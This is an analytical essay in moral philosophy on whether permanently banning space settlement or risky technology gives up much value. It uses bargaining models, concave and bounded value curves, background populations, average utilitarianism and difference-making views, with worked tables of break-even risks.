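Trades between possible universes are speculative, but people with different values can also trade within this one. *Stratified Utopia* describes what the result might look like. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or being admired by friends, can be satisfied with modest resources near Earth in the fairly near future. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, apply equally to every galaxy and every era. Space is therefore divided into shells around Earth. Earth itself remains recognizably human, but without horrors such as extreme poverty. People with redesigned bodies live further out, followed by simulated worlds and finally by matter arranged to produce as much value as possible, in forms that present-day people might not understand.

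If people with exotic values get 99 percent of the cosmos and people with mundane values get the other 1 percent, each group gets about 99 percent of what it wants. This is because 99 percent of the cosmos is 99 percent as good as all of it by exotic values, and 1 percent is almost as good as all of it by mundane values.

The essay shows how bargaining could produce this division. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values and y the share of distant resources that does. The two sides have these utilities:

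- mundane: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- exotic: x + 100y

If they split everything equally, each side gets 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. The second division is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

The same division maximizes the weighted sum of the two utilities as long as neither is weighted more than 100 times as heavily as the other. People can therefore disagree greatly about the exchange rate between the utilities and still agree about who should get which stars. Such disagreement matters more for a ban, because a ban makes either the nearby society or the distant galaxies more likely at the expense of the other.

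Others have proposed similar divisions with even smaller shares for humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that could get far more wellbeing from resources than humans can. Giving these minds 99.99 percent of resources and humans the rest would be about 99.99 percent as good as possible for a total utilitarian. It might also be at least 90 percent as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because advanced technology would make even that small share enormous. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians use all the other galaxies, giving up only about one part in 20 billion.

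Describing such a division is much easier than reaching it. *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of something like it at about 5 percent, which comes from multiplying four rough guesses:

- 75 percent that resources go to whoever values them most
- 50 percent that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the cosmos
- 45 percent that they still want different resources by then
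- 30 percent that the division lasts

The third guess could be wrong if people told powerful AI systems to make them as much money as possible, because the systems might then compete for distant galaxies that their owners had no use for.

Some values conflict over what happens on Earth, so dividing up distant galaxies can't satisfy both sides. One critic of the essay described a person who sees wild nature as full of terrible suffering and another who would find a fully managed environment a kind of torture. The author replied that such conflicts are rare, because people who worry that much about wild animals usually care about the whole universe, but admitted that disputes over holy sites such as the Temple Mount have no easy solution.

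### What a ban does to the bargain

People with satiable values would lose little under a permanent ban, but they would also lose little if others settled distant space safely. If expansion is safe, a permanent ban deprives people with insatiable values of an enormous amount while giving people with satiable values almost nothing.

Even so, a majority might pass such a ban. As *Convergence and Compromise* points out, majorities can ban things they don't especially value but that a minority values highly. For example, most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, although these are arguably not very harmful and some people value them highly.

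The bargain breaks down if the technology endangers everyone. Extra resources add little for people with satiable values, so they are easy to satisfy when their neighbors' plans are harmless but almost impossible to compensate for danger. Suppose a ban would give them a future 98 percent as good as the best possible one. Even if the settlers offered them every star in the galaxy, this could raise the figure to 100 percent at most, so they should refuse any deal that carries more than a 2 percent risk of extinction. People with linear values would accept almost any risk. If the risk is between 2 percent and nearly 100 percent, no offer of resources would satisfy both sides.

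Developing a dangerous technology far from Earth might reduce the risk to people at home. A pathogen that killed everyone in a distant system would probably stay there. A hostile AI or a self-replicating machine might spread, so Earth would need to be able to defend itself. Forethought finds it plausible that a star system could resist an attacker with far more resources, because the distances are enormous, specific targets are hard to hit from light-years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If that is right, a civilization could ban a technology near home and let willing settlers develop it elsewhere at their own risk. But the settlers would need a safe way to get there, and many of the most worrying technologies could be developed on Earth long before anyone reached another star.

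A long pause is often a better compromise than a permanent ban. By Ord's estimate, people with linear values would lose only about 0.02 percent of the reachable resources by waiting a million years. They could offer to wait until expansion was safe for everyone, in exchange for a promise that it would eventually happen. *Stratified Utopia* rejects a version in which mundane values get the first million years and exotic values get everything afterwards, because people's descendants would then have to hand over their homes. A pause followed by settlement elsewhere avoids this problem, since Earth and the nearby stars would stay as they were.

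The promise is the weak point of the agreement, because people with satiable values would have little reason to keep it after the other side had waited for a million years. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligent AI could enforce unbreakable contracts. But the ban might cover advanced AI, in which case the settlers would have to rely on the goodwill of people born after the agreement was made.

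Bargaining also makes extortion possible. If one person cares deeply about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. The first person may then be worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

### What very rich people would want

So far, these bargains have assumed that people's values stay satiable, but people who seem satiable now might want much more once they are rich. Economists describe such people with a quasilinear utility function:

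**U = f(x) + g(y)**

Here x is what someone spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The function f flattens out as spending rises, while g is roughly a straight line. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds more utility than one spent on moral aims when people are poor, but less once they are rich enough, so every extra dollar then goes to moral aims.

Suppose someone's utility is ln x + y/10^9, where x is their spending on themselves and y is their spending on moral aims, both measured in multiples of today's average consumption. They would spend nothing on moral aims until their own consumption reached a billion times today's average, so today they would look entirely selfish. But if eight billion people shared the Sun's output equally, each would have about 3 × 10^13 times as much power as the average person uses now. If wealth rose in proportion, this person would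 spend one billion units on themselves and the remaining 99.997 percent on moral aims. Their moral spending would add about 30,000 to their utility, while their spending on themselves would add about 21.

Such a person would have a break-even risk close to 100 percent, even though a moral purchase matters to them only a billionth as much as the first unit they spend on themselves. It is therefore hard to tell from people's behavior at present levels of wealth whether their values are satiable. Forethought notes that people with quasilinear utility might get most of what they want from an agreement made now, by securing the goods they care about most. But once they were very rich, only more resources would satisfy them.

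Some optimists use the argument to conclude that if nearly everyone has at least a weak wish to do good, nearly all the resources of the cosmos will eventually go to good purposes. MacAskill accepts that most resources would probably go to whichever desires level off most slowly, but doubts that these would be the right ones. Someone might want a thousand more years of bliss as much as the first thousand, or a thousand more blissful copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or fill them with shrines to themselves. Even people with moral aims could be mistaken about what is good and use their galaxies to build endless temples.

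Charitable giving by today's billionaires lends some support to these doubts. *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. But billionaires probably reinvest most of what they earn, and philanthropy may account for 20 to 50 percent of what they spend. They are also far poorer than the people in the argument, so their giving isn't a very strong test of it.

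MacAskill guesses that people with the right kind of altruistic aims would be about ten times as common among those with roughly linear desires as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred had such aims and everyone had equal wealth, these people would control about a tenth of the resources that people with linear desires used.

If only a tenth of the cosmos goes to good use and the rest is worthless, the value share of a one-star civilization rises from 10^-22 to 10^-21 on the linear theory, which would barely affect someone certain of that theory. It can matter much more to someone who is unsure. Suppose the future people would actually build is worth 0.1 on the unlimited theory in Forethought's table and still worth 1 on the two theories with ceilings. If the gap from extinction to the best feasible future is set equal across the theories, that future's average value is 0.7.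 Common-sense utopia, at 0.53, has 76 percent of that value, and the break-even risk falls from 47 to 24 percent. With pairwise comparison, the break-even risk falls only from 99.97 to 99.7 percent.

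## Where the value curve bends

In Forethought's table, common-sense utopia has 80 percent of the best possible value under both theories that put a ceiling on value, but that percentage would be far smaller if the ceiling were much higher.

Diminishing returns alone don't determine how much value a ban would lose. If a value curve starts at zero and is concave, a civilization with a share r of the resources keeps at least a share r of the value, but concavity guarantees nothing more. A curve can bend along its whole length and still leave a civilization around one star with barely more than 10^-22 of the value. To find out how much is lost, one has to choose a particular curve and do the calculation.

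### Four kinds of curve

Let N be the number of star systems whose resources a civilization uses. The full future has N = 10^22, one galaxy has 5 × 10^11, and Earth alone, living on the sunlight that reaches it, has 4.5 × 10^-10. Suppose every civilization uses its resources equally well. Value could then grow in proportion to:

- N, on the linear view
- N^a, a power curve, where a is less than 1
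- ln(1 + N/k), a logarithmic curve, where k sets the scale at which it starts to bend
- 1 − 2^(−N/h), a curve with a ceiling, where h is the quantity of resources that gets halfway there

A civilization's value share, s, is its value divided by the value at N = 10^22. Each cell below shows s, then the break-even risk, 1 − s.

| Curve | Earth alone | One star system | One galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
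| Linear | 4.5 × 10^-32; nearly 100% | 10^-22; nearly 100% | 5 × 10^-11; nearly 100% |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 2 × 10^-16; nearly 100% | 10^-11; nearly 100% | 7 × 10^-6; 99.9993% |
| Very flat power curve (a = 0.0137) | 0.37; 63% | 0.50; 50% | 0.72; 28% |
| Logarithmic, k = 1 star system | 9 × 10^-12; nearly 100% | 0.014; 98.6% | 0.53; 47% |
| Logarithmic, k = 10^-10 star systems | 0.023; 97.7% | 0.31; 69% | 0.68; 32% |
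| Ceiling, h = 1 star system | 3 × 10^-10; nearly 100% | 0.50; 50% | 1.00; nearly 0% |
| Ceiling, h = 1 galaxy | 6 × 10^-22; nearly 100% | 1.4 × 10^-12; nearly 100% | 0.50; 50% |
| Ceiling, h = all 10^22 star systems | 6 × 10^-32; nearly 100% | 1.4 × 10^-22; nearly 100% | 7 × 10^-11; nearly 100% |

In the linear row, each value share is simply the resource share.

### Power curves

On a power curve, cutting resources to a tenth always removes the same proportion of the value. With a square root, that proportion is 68 percent. A single star system is 22 such cuts below the full future, which is why it keeps so little of the value. A galaxy is about ten cuts down and keeps seven parts in a million.

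For one star system to keep half the value, each cut can remove only about 3 percent, which requires a to be about 0.014 (third row of the table). A ban then seems to sacrifice fairly little value, even for a civilization confined to Earth.

But the same curve applies to very small civilizations. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts, or 1,500 watts per person. On this curve, a world that never used more than 12 trillion watts would have about a third of the value of the full future, and a world with one inhabitant using 1,500 watts would have 24 percent. To justify a ban against a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, *a* would have to be about 0.002. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting the result, because the world with one inhabitant would then have 80 percent of the value of 10^22 settled stars.

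### Logarithmic curves

A logarithmic curve is almost straight while N is much smaller than k. Once N is much larger than k, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. If one galaxy is already much larger than k, going from one galaxy to ten is worth as much as going from a billion galaxies to ten billion.

If k is one star system, a civilization around one star has just reached the bend. Its value is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with 50.7 for the full future, so it keeps 1.4 percent of the value. A civilization limited to Earth is far below the bend and keeps almost nothing, while one spanning a galaxy is far enough above it to keep just over half.

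If k is 10^-10 star systems, the curve bends at less than a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth. One star system is 10^10 times k and the full future is 10^32 times k, so one star system has 10/32, or 31 percent, of the full future's value. Earth is barely past the bend and has 2 percent. The two logarithmic rows differ only in the unit used for resources in the formula, and that changes one star system's share by a factor of more than 20.

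People can easily choose a unit without noticing. In Ord's extended version of the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by power use, level 0 is ancient Mesopotamia at 10^8 watts, level 1 a planet, level 2 a star, level 3 a galaxy and level 4 the affectable universe. Humanity is at level 0.55. Ord uses the scale only to measure power, but someone might feel that each level is an equally large achievement and therefore adds equal value. One star system would then have half the value of the full future, and today's world about an eighth. This is roughly a logarithmic curve that starts to bend at the power use of ancient Mesopotamia, and there is no obvious ethical reason for it to bend there.

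Even a generous choice of the unit k doesn't make the loss from a ban very small. For one star system to keep 90 percent of the value, k would have to be about 10^-198 star systems, which is too small to be physically meaningful.

Forethought's *Better Futures* sets aside all concave curves without a ceiling because they combine a problem of bounded views, violating separability, with a problem of the linear view, favoring tiny chances of enormous value over guarantees of extremely good outcomes.

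### Curves with a ceiling

If h is one star system, a civilization with one star system keeps half the value by definition. A galaxy contains 5 × 10^11 star systems, so the fraction of value still missing is one half to the power of 5 × 10^11. Forbidding people to leave the galaxy would therefore lose practically no value.

Earth's share on this curve is only 3 × 10^-10 because Earth uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and a bounded curve is almost a straight line far below its ceiling. This may surprise people who use bounded views to explain why a happy planet is good enough. When N/h is small, 1 − 2^(−N/h) is very close to 0.69 × N/h. Even at a hundredth of the halfway point, the error is only about a third of one percent. Two Earths are therefore almost exactly twice as good as one, and a thousand are almost exactly a thousand times as good. Someone with this view should accept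 a 50 percent risk of catastrophe to get from one star to all the others, but near-certain catastrophe to get from one planet's sunlight to a whole star's.

Most of the rise in the value share happens over a short stretch of the curve. The share passes 10 percent at 0.15 star systems and 90 percent at 3.3, a 22-fold increase in resources. The full future has about 2 × 10^31 times the resources of Earth alone, so for nearly every amount in between, a ban gives up either almost all of the value or almost none of it. Near the bend, a ban's exact terms could matter a great deal. If people could settle ten star systems instead of one, the break-even risk would fall from 50 percent to 0.1 percent.

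In the last two rows, one star system keeps less of the value as the ceiling rises. If h is a galaxy, the system keeps about a trillionth. If h is everything humanity could reach, the system keeps 1.4 × 10^-22, only 1.4 times its share under the linear view. Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?* therefore treats views with extremely high ceilings as linear in practice.

Where a curve flattens matters more than whether it has a ceiling. The square root has no ceiling, yet it gives one star system seven times the share that the system gets from the bounded curve with its halfway point at one galaxy. The logarithmic curve with the smaller unit has no ceiling either, yet it gives Earth over 70 million times the share that Earth gets from the bounded curve with its halfway point at one star system.

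The shape of the curve near its ceiling matters too, but mainly to civilizations already past the halfway point. Forethought's draft on the saturation view uses two other formulas, x/(1 + x) and x/(1 + x^m)^(1/m), to describe how the value of one kind of experience levels off. The second stays nearly straight for longer as m gets larger. With m = 10, the curve is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its ceiling.

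We can apply these formulas to whole civilizations by setting the halfway point of each curve at one star system. A civilization with a tenth of a star system then keeps 9 percent of the value on x/(1 + x), 7 percent on the curve in the table and 5 percent on the straighter curve. With ten star systems, the break-even risks are 9 percent, 0.1 percent and one in 100 million, in the same order. Value can therefore seem nearly linear at every scale people have experienced, even if further expansion would add almost none.

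Errors in the astronomy matter far less. Richard Gott and colleagues estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars, a fifth of the figure used here. Ord's power figures imply an even lower total, 10^20 Suns, but using it would raise one star system's share only from 10^-11 to 10^-10 on the square-root curve and from 1.4 to 1.5 percent on the logarithmic curve with k = 1.

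### Counting people or variety instead of energy

The table measures resources by energy, which makes Earth look tiny next to the Sun. Counting people instead can make Earth's share much larger. If Earth could comfortably hold 10 billion people and the whole solar system would hold the 100 billion of common-sense utopia, Earth alone would have a tenth of the solar system's population. If 100 billion people also get halfway to the ceiling, Earth's value share is 7 percent instead of 3 × 10^-10.

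This works only because common-sense utopia uses so little of the Sun's energy. At 1,500 watts each, a hundred billion people need less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. A civilization that used all of that output to support people could support about 3 × 10^23 of them, compared with about 10^14 on the sunlight reaching Earth. The gap between Earth and the solar system would then be as large in population as in energy. Counting people therefore reduces the estimated loss from a ban on leaving Earth only if people would leave most of the Sun's energy unused anyway.

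If variety is what matters, the curve has a natural ceiling. Suppose there are K kinds of life worth having and each new life is equally likely to be of any kind. Nearly all early lives are of new kinds, but later ones increasingly repeat kinds that have already existed. After n lives, the expected share of kinds that have existed is about 1 − e^(−n/K), which is the bounded curve from the table with its halfway point at 0.69 × K lives.

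If there are 10^24 kinds of life, in line with Forethought's "trillions of trillions", common-sense utopia covers so few of them that the break-even risk is 99.9995 percent. A galaxy of such societies would have enough people to cover every kind many times over. Humanity would then lose nearly all the value by giving up other stars, but none by giving up only other galaxies.

The answer reverses if the 10^24 kinds are kinds of experience. If each person has a million different experiences, common-sense utopia contains 5 × 10^24 experiences. These cover 99.3 percent of the kinds, so the break-even risk is 0.7 percent. One would have to be very sure whether to count lives or experiences before relying on either answer.

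A restrained civilization might also be unable to produce some kinds of life and experience at all, such as the artificial forms of life that Forethought considers valuable. Suppose human-like experiences are 1 percent of the valuable kinds, and a ban on advanced AI rules out the rest. The value share could then never exceed 1 percent, even if humans settled every star.

Variety of cultures might be much easier to exhaust. Suppose there are a million cultures worth having and each needs 100,000 people. A hundred billion people could sustain a million cultures at once. If these were chosen at random, with repeats, they would include 63 percent of the possibilities. If a new random selection replaced them every thousand years, 99 percent would have existed after 5,000 years. Ten billion people on Earth would take 50,000 years to do the same, which isn't long for a civilization that could last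 hundreds of millions of years. With these made-up but not absurd numbers, confinement to one planet would sacrifice little cultural variety in the long run, as long as people kept inventing new ways to live.

Patience could matter even more if value depends on how much computation a civilization performs, as it might if many of its members are digital. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, the same energy could support about a trillion times as much computation as it does now. A civilization that saved one star system's energy until then could do twice as much computation as a whole galaxy's energy could support today. If h were the computation a galaxy's energy could support today, waiting would raise the civilization's value share from about a trillionth to 75 percent.

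On the linear view, waiting wouldn't help, because an unrestricted civilization could also wait and would keep the same advantage. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper limit, since it may be impossible to build computers that work reliably at such low temperatures. A ban on advanced computing might also rule out this strategy.

Even someone who thinks happiness simply adds up could face diminishing returns for practical reasons. Forethought gives the example of utilitarians trying to maximize the chance of creating infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each additional galaxy would raise their chance of success by less than the one before. If one star system were enough to test most of the plausible methods, they might lose little from a ban on leaving it. But if some method worked, they might want to create as much infinite value as possible, and more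 resources would again be proportionally better.

### How high the ceiling can be

The argument that bans sacrifice little value works only if the ceiling on value is low enough for a confined civilization to get near it. But the ceiling must also be high enough that today's world isn't already close, or the argument would justify banning far too much. If a future that stayed at today's scale had 95 percent of the possible value, the same formula would make it wrong to accept a 6 percent risk of catastrophe for any amount of growth, even within the solar system.

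Forethought calls the range between these limits relatively small. Its size depends on what the ban allows. Suppose a civilization confined to one star keeps at least 90 percent of the value, while one that stays at today's power use gets at most 10 percent. On the bounded curve in the table, h must then be between about 80 trillion watts (less than seven times what humanity uses now) and 1.2 × 10^26 watts (30 percent of the Sun's output). The upper limit is over a trillion times the lower one. This range is small only compared with the full range of possible ceilings, since the full future would use more than 10^35 times as much power as humanity does today.

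For a civilization confined to Earth's sunlight, the upper limit falls to about 5 × 10^16 watts, less than 700 times the lower limit. Someone who thinks humanity should grow far beyond its present scale, but that never leaving Earth would be fine, has to place the ceiling quite precisely.

Counting lives gives another range for h. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If those lives account for no more than a tenth of all possible value, h must be at least 7 × 10^11 lives. If the 5 × 10^18 people in common-sense utopia are enough to reach 90 percent, h must be at most 1.5 × 10^18 lives. If h were only 10 billion lives, people who have already lived would account for 99.9 percent of all possible value.

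Reactions to gambles can help locate the ceiling, but the ceiling they imply isn't low enough to make the losses from a ban small. Forethought describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best possible future and a 90 percent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. Because of the delay, people alive today could refuse the gamble for reasons other than fear for their own lives. Forethought reports a strong intuition in favor of the guaranteed utopia but ultimately considers that intuition mistaken. If the utopia uses one star system's resources, refusing the gamble implies that h is below about 6.6 star systems. A ban is justified against a 10 percent risk only if h is below 0.3, so someone could be right to refuse the gamble but wrong to support the ban.

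A person with no idea where the ceiling is might give equal weight to every order of magnitude between humanity's present power use and the output of all 10^22 stars. That spread is arbitrary, but under it, average value rises almost logarithmically with resources, because each tenfold increase passes about the same number of possible ceilings. One star system's average share is about 38 percent of the full value, so its break-even risk is 62 percent. This calculation also assumes that the full future is equally valuable wherever the ceiling lies. If a higher ceiling makes the full future worth more, the cases in which a ban forfeits nearly all the value should count for more, which raises the break-even risk.

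## Whether to count the whole universe or only what humanity adds

The curves in the last section all start at zero, as if the universe would contain nothing good without humanity. But there may be other civilizations beyond our reach. If they are flourishing, the universe is already some way up the curve, and our future only affects how much further up it goes.

Forethought argues that most ceilings on value are irrelevant in practice if they apply to the whole universe. The universe is so large that everything humanity could ever add would move the total only a short way along the curve, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Someone who believed in such a ceiling should therefore choose as if value were linear, and accept almost any risk to avoid a permanent ban.

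We can check this by adding a background to a bounded curve. Let b be the amount of good that will exist whatever humanity does, measured in happy star systems. If a restrained civilization has x star systems and the full future has N, the value share is

**s = [f(b + x) − f(b)] / [f(b + N) − f(b)]**

On the curve f(x) = x/(x + h), which is halfway to its ceiling at h, a background has a simple effect. It moves the halfway point for humanity's own contribution from h to h + b. With h at one star system, the results are:

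| Good elsewhere, in star systems | Value share and break-even risk, one star system | Value share and break-even risk, one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50; 50% | 1.00; nearly 0% |
| 1 | 0.33; 67% | 1.00; nearly 0% |
| 10^6 | 10^-6; 99.9999% | 0.999998; 0.0002% |
| 10^12 | 10^-12; nearly 100% | 0.33; 67% |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | 10^-22; nearly 100% | 5 × 10^-11; nearly 100% |

The last row uses Tarsney and Thomas's (2024) estimate, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, that the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than the part humanity could reach. If each of the 153 other regions of that size held a civilization as large as our full future, the value shares would be nearly identical to those of the linear view.

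Even a small amount of happy life elsewhere can undermine the case for a ban. If h is a tenth of a star system and humanity is alone, a civilization around one star keeps 91 percent of the value, so the break-even risk is 9 percent. If there is one other equally happy star system anywhere in the universe, the break-even risk rises to 52 percent.

### When a background doesn't straighten the curve

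Forethought's argument fails for some bounded curves, such as 1 − 2^(−N/h), where each additional h of good closes half of the remaining gap to the ceiling. On this curve, good that exists elsewhere in the universe shrinks the value of the restrained future and the full future by the same factor. If h is one star system, a civilization around one star keeps half the value of the full future no matter how many aliens there are.

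On the tanh curve, which Forethought uses elsewhere as its example of a ceiling, a large background even strengthens the case for a ban. A common-sense utopia containing one unit of wellbeing has a value share of 0.76 if humanity is alone and 0.86 with a large background, so the break-even risk falls from 24 to 14 percent.

A step along a curve is nearly straight if it is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, which is not the same as being small compared with everything else in the universe. The curve x/(x + h) bends more gradually as the background grows, but the other two curves don't.

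The background might also have already brought the universe's value close to its maximum. On the curve 1 − 2^(−N/h), with h equal to one star system and 1,000 happy star systems elsewhere, humanity's whole future could add only about 10^-301 of the maximum value. The break-even risk for a one-star civilization is still 50 percent, because it depends only on how our possible futures compare with one another. But extinction, a ban and the full future would be so close in value that almost any other consideration, such as a promise or the interests of people alive now, should decide between them. If the curve goes completely flat, all three are equally good and there is no break-even risk.

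Uncertainty about aliens is a further problem for Forethought's argument. Suppose someone accepts the curve x/(x + h), with h set to one star system, and thinks there is a 99 percent chance that 10^12 happy star systems exist elsewhere and a 1 percent chance that humanity is alone. If the aliens exist, our full future would add about a trillionth of the maximum value. If we are alone, it would add nearly all of it. The 1 percent possibility therefore accounts for almost all the expected value, so the break-even risk for a one-star civilization is 50 percent, the same as if we were certainly alone.

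Value would be nearly linear in practice only if this person put the chance that humanity is alone far below one in a trillion. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence that aliens exist. It is odd to base such a decision on a possibility one thinks is 99 percent likely to be false, but people who believe in a low ceiling can't easily avoid it.

### Average wellbeing in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for theories that don't simply add up the value of each life. In their paper, the "background population" is everyone whose existence doesn't depend on our choices, including animals that have already died and any aliens we can't affect.

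The result is easiest to see for average utilitarianism. Suppose the background contains Z beings with average wellbeing c, and humanity adds n people with average wellbeing w. The overall average rises by

**(w − c) × n / (n + Z)**

This is the curve from the table above, with its halfway point at Z. When n is much smaller than Z, the rise is almost proportional to n. So with a large enough background, average utilitarianism agrees with a theory that adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below c.

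How large the background is depends on who counts. Besides the 10^11 or so humans who have ever lived, Tarsney and Thomas estimate that there have been at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Suppose common-sense utopia has 5 × 10^18 people, the full future has 10^22 times as many, and they are all equally well off and better off than the background average. An average utilitarian's break-even risks are then:

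| Background population | Size | Value share of common-sense utopia | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10^11 | nearly 1 | 1 in 50 million |
| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10^20 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 153 civilizations as large as our full future | 8 × 10^42 | 10^-22 | nearly 100% |

So an average utilitarian who counts mammals but not fish could support a ban to avoid a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while one who also counts fish should accept a 98 percent risk rather than a ban. If each past mammal counts for only a fiftieth of a human, a weight the philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, the break-even risk in the second row falls to about 0.3 percent. Tarsney and Thomas reply that giving simpler animals less weight seems to conflict with giving everyone's interests equal consideration.

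Variable-value theories multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. They give the same result in the limit of a large background population, because the function is then close to its maximum and only the average can still change much. No single background size is large enough for all of these theories, though, because the function can stay nearly linear up to any given population size. The earlier calculation for these theories, in which a ban lost value only by making lives worse, counted only humans.

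The theorems assume a finite number of beings, and how large the background must be depends on the options being compared. An earlier version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), adds that treating distant beings as background assumes causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. If our decision is linked to similar decisions by distant civilizations, we can't necessarily treat what they do as fixed.

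Some egalitarian theories also come to resemble additive theories that give extra weight to the worse off. One exception ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If enough people already have wellbeing 100, this theory implies that adding two people with wellbeing 99 is better than adding one with 98 and one with 1,000. The person at 1,000 comes after everyone at 100 in the ranking, so their wellbeing counts for almost nothing.

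Tarsney and Thomas also calculate what the present generation should sacrifice to reduce extinction risk, if average wellbeing is what matters. They assume 10 billion people now, 10^17 future people who are twice as well off, a background average of zero and a 50 percent risk of extinction. Giving up 1 percent of present wellbeing is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least:

- half a percentage point with no background population
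- one in 400,000 with a background of 10^13
- one in 2 billion with a background of 10^20

The second case provides good support for a ban, because the background population is much larger than the present population but much smaller than the restrained future's 10^17 people. Survival matters enormously, but making the future even larger would add very little, since 10^17 people would already bring average wellbeing close to the highest level that any number of equally happy people could achieve.

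### Leaving out what we can't affect

One could avoid all these complications by counting only beings in our causal future, meaning those we could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with identical values against each other.

Suppose Rosa chooses today and Karl tomorrow, and each wants the highest average wellbeing among people they could still affect. Rosa must create either a person with wellbeing 0, who will die before Karl chooses, or a person with wellbeing −1, who will live at the same time as the people Karl creates. Karl must then create either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6.

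If Rosa creates the person at 0, Karl will ignore that person and create the one at 6, giving Rosa an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Karl will create the three people at 5, because they bring the average he cares about to 3.5, while the person at 6 would bring it to only 2.5. Rosa therefore creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

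A difference-making view instead values the difference between what happens and what would have happened without humanity, and sets an upper limit on that value. Forethought compares humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this view, only what happens inside our bubble matters, however many others there are. The break-even risks from the last section then apply unchanged, and a ban can again give up little value if the upper limit is low.

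The main objection is that such a view can prefer an option that is worse for the world. The following example adapts one from Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*. A fair coin determines both whether distant aliens flourish and whether unrestricted development would kill us. The table gives the total amount of good in the universe:

| | Heads: aliens flourish, development is fatal | Tails: no aliens, development is safe |
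|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct anyway | 10 | 0 |
| Permanent ban | 20 | 10 |
| Unrestricted development | 10 | 30 |

The ban gives an even chance of a total good of 10 or 20, and development gives an even chance of 10 or 30. Development stochastically dominates the ban, which means that it is at least as likely to reach any given level of total good and more likely to reach some levels, in this case those above 20 and up to 30.

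A difference-making view counts only what humanity adds. The ban adds 10 either way, while development adds 0 or 30. On the curve x/(x + 10), the ban is worth 0.5 and development is worth half of 0.75, or 0.375, so the ban is better on this view. Applying the same curve to the universe's total instead gives 0.58 for the ban and 0.63 for development.

A defender could reply that no real coin links aliens to our extinction. However, *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that enough uncertainty about the background can make one option dominate another when neither would otherwise. Suppose we have a best guess about how much good exists elsewhere, and the probability of other amounts halves with every 100 units of distance from that guess. If the amount elsewhere is independent of our survival, a 50 percent chance of adding 30 units still dominates a certainty of adding 10.

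With the same uncertainty about the background, a gamble with less than about a 7 percent chance of success can't dominate the certain 10 units, however large the prize. The objection therefore counts against some bans without implying that we should accept near-certain extinction to avoid one. If the uncertainty were much greater, gambles with much smaller chances of success could dominate too.

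Greaves and colleagues also show that people who care about the difference they themselves make can together produce a result that is worse by their own standard. There might be 100 distant civilizations, each with a difference-making view and a halfway point of one star system. Each can stay around one star or take an independent 40 percent chance of filling 10^22 star systems, with extinction otherwise. They all stay, because each values staying at 0.5 and the gamble at only 0.4, and the universe gets 100 happy star systems. If they had all gambled, about 40 would probably have succeeded, filling 4 × 10^23 star systems. Gambling would have been better even if the value of the universe as a whole levelled off just as early, because the chance that all 100 would fail is less than one in 10^22.

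Greaves and colleagues say that difference-making preferences don't express pure benevolence, but not that they are always morally wrong. Someone could still care about humanity's own story the way people care about their lives being meaningful. But that is a different reason for a ban from wanting the universe to contain as much good as possible.

*Better difference-making views* proposes one repair, which is to ignore which outcomes happen in which circumstances. Each option's outcomes are listed from worst to best, and extinction's list is subtracted from each of the others. In the example, extinction gives 0 and 10, the ban gives 10 and 20, and development gives 10 and 30. The ban then adds 10 and 10, while development adds 10 and 20, so development ranks higher. This avoids the mistake, but the view no longer supports the ban.

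### Giving each life less weight in a larger universe

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a universe twice as large generally isn't twice as important. If two universes are equally simple but one has a size of 10^20 and the other 10^30, he might care twice as much about the larger one, or only very slightly more, but not 10^10 times as much. Each life therefore matters much less to him in the larger universe.

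He holds this view partly because unlimited value creates a problem for gambles. Some universes with unimaginably large populations seem only about 2^1000 times less likely than ours. Their populations are large enough to outweigh even that tiny probability, so the expected number of happy people has no finite value.

Christiano's discount doesn't improve the case for a restrained civilization, because he also thinks that, within any one universe, twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good. If the universe's size reduces the weight of every life by the same factor, a civilization around one star still has about 10^-22 of the value of one that fills the reachable universe.

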